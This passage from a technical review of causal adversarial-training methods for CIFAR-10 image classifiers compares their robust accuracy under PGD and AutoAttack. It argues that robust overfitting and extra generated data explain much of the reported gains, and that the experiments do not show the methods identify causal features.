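The CausalAdv results show how large this effect can be. Ordinary adversarial training reached 51.9% accuracy under PGD at its best point but fell to 46.4% by the end of training. CausalAdv scored 51.8% at the end, 5.4 points higher, but stopping ordinary adversarial training at its best point would have worked equally well. When both methods stop at their best points, CausalAdv leads by 2.5 points, so overfitting accounts for more than half of the difference at the end.

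HICAT also reduced overfitting. The gap between its accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images from CIFAR-10 was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for UIAT. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model memorised less background noise, but any successful regulariser would narrow this gap.

A non-causal method can also produce gains of similar size. Zhang and colleagues list 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack for hypersphere embedding, which changes how adversarial training uses normalisation. That is higher than adversarial training with CausalAdv's style terms (51.6%) and slightly lower than TRADES with those terms (54.1%).

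Extra data can improve robustness more than any of these methods. When Luo and colleagues added 200,000 computer-generated pictures to HICAT's training set, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 54.6% to 61.3%. This gain of 6.8 points is nearly three times HICAT's original advantage over UIAT. An earlier method without HICAT's causal components had reached 61.4% on the same type of network with 100 million generated pictures.

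HICAT came close to that result with one five-hundredth as many generated pictures and one-twentieth as many passes through the data. Its causal components may have made the extra pictures more useful, but the two training procedures also differed in other ways. A matched test, in which all three methods used 50,000 generated pictures, is more informative. HICAT still scored highest, at 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for DHAT and 54.6% for UIAT.

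Weak attacks are less likely to explain the gains that persist under AutoAttack, though they could account for part of CausalIB's improvement. The experiments give fairly good evidence that some of the added components increase robustness, but much weaker evidence that they do so by identifying causes. A test of that claim would change the supposed cause and the supposed shortcut separately, as Waterbirds does with birds and backgrounds. Accuracy under small perturbations cannot replace such a test, because a model can become less sensitive to every feature without learning which ones determine the label.
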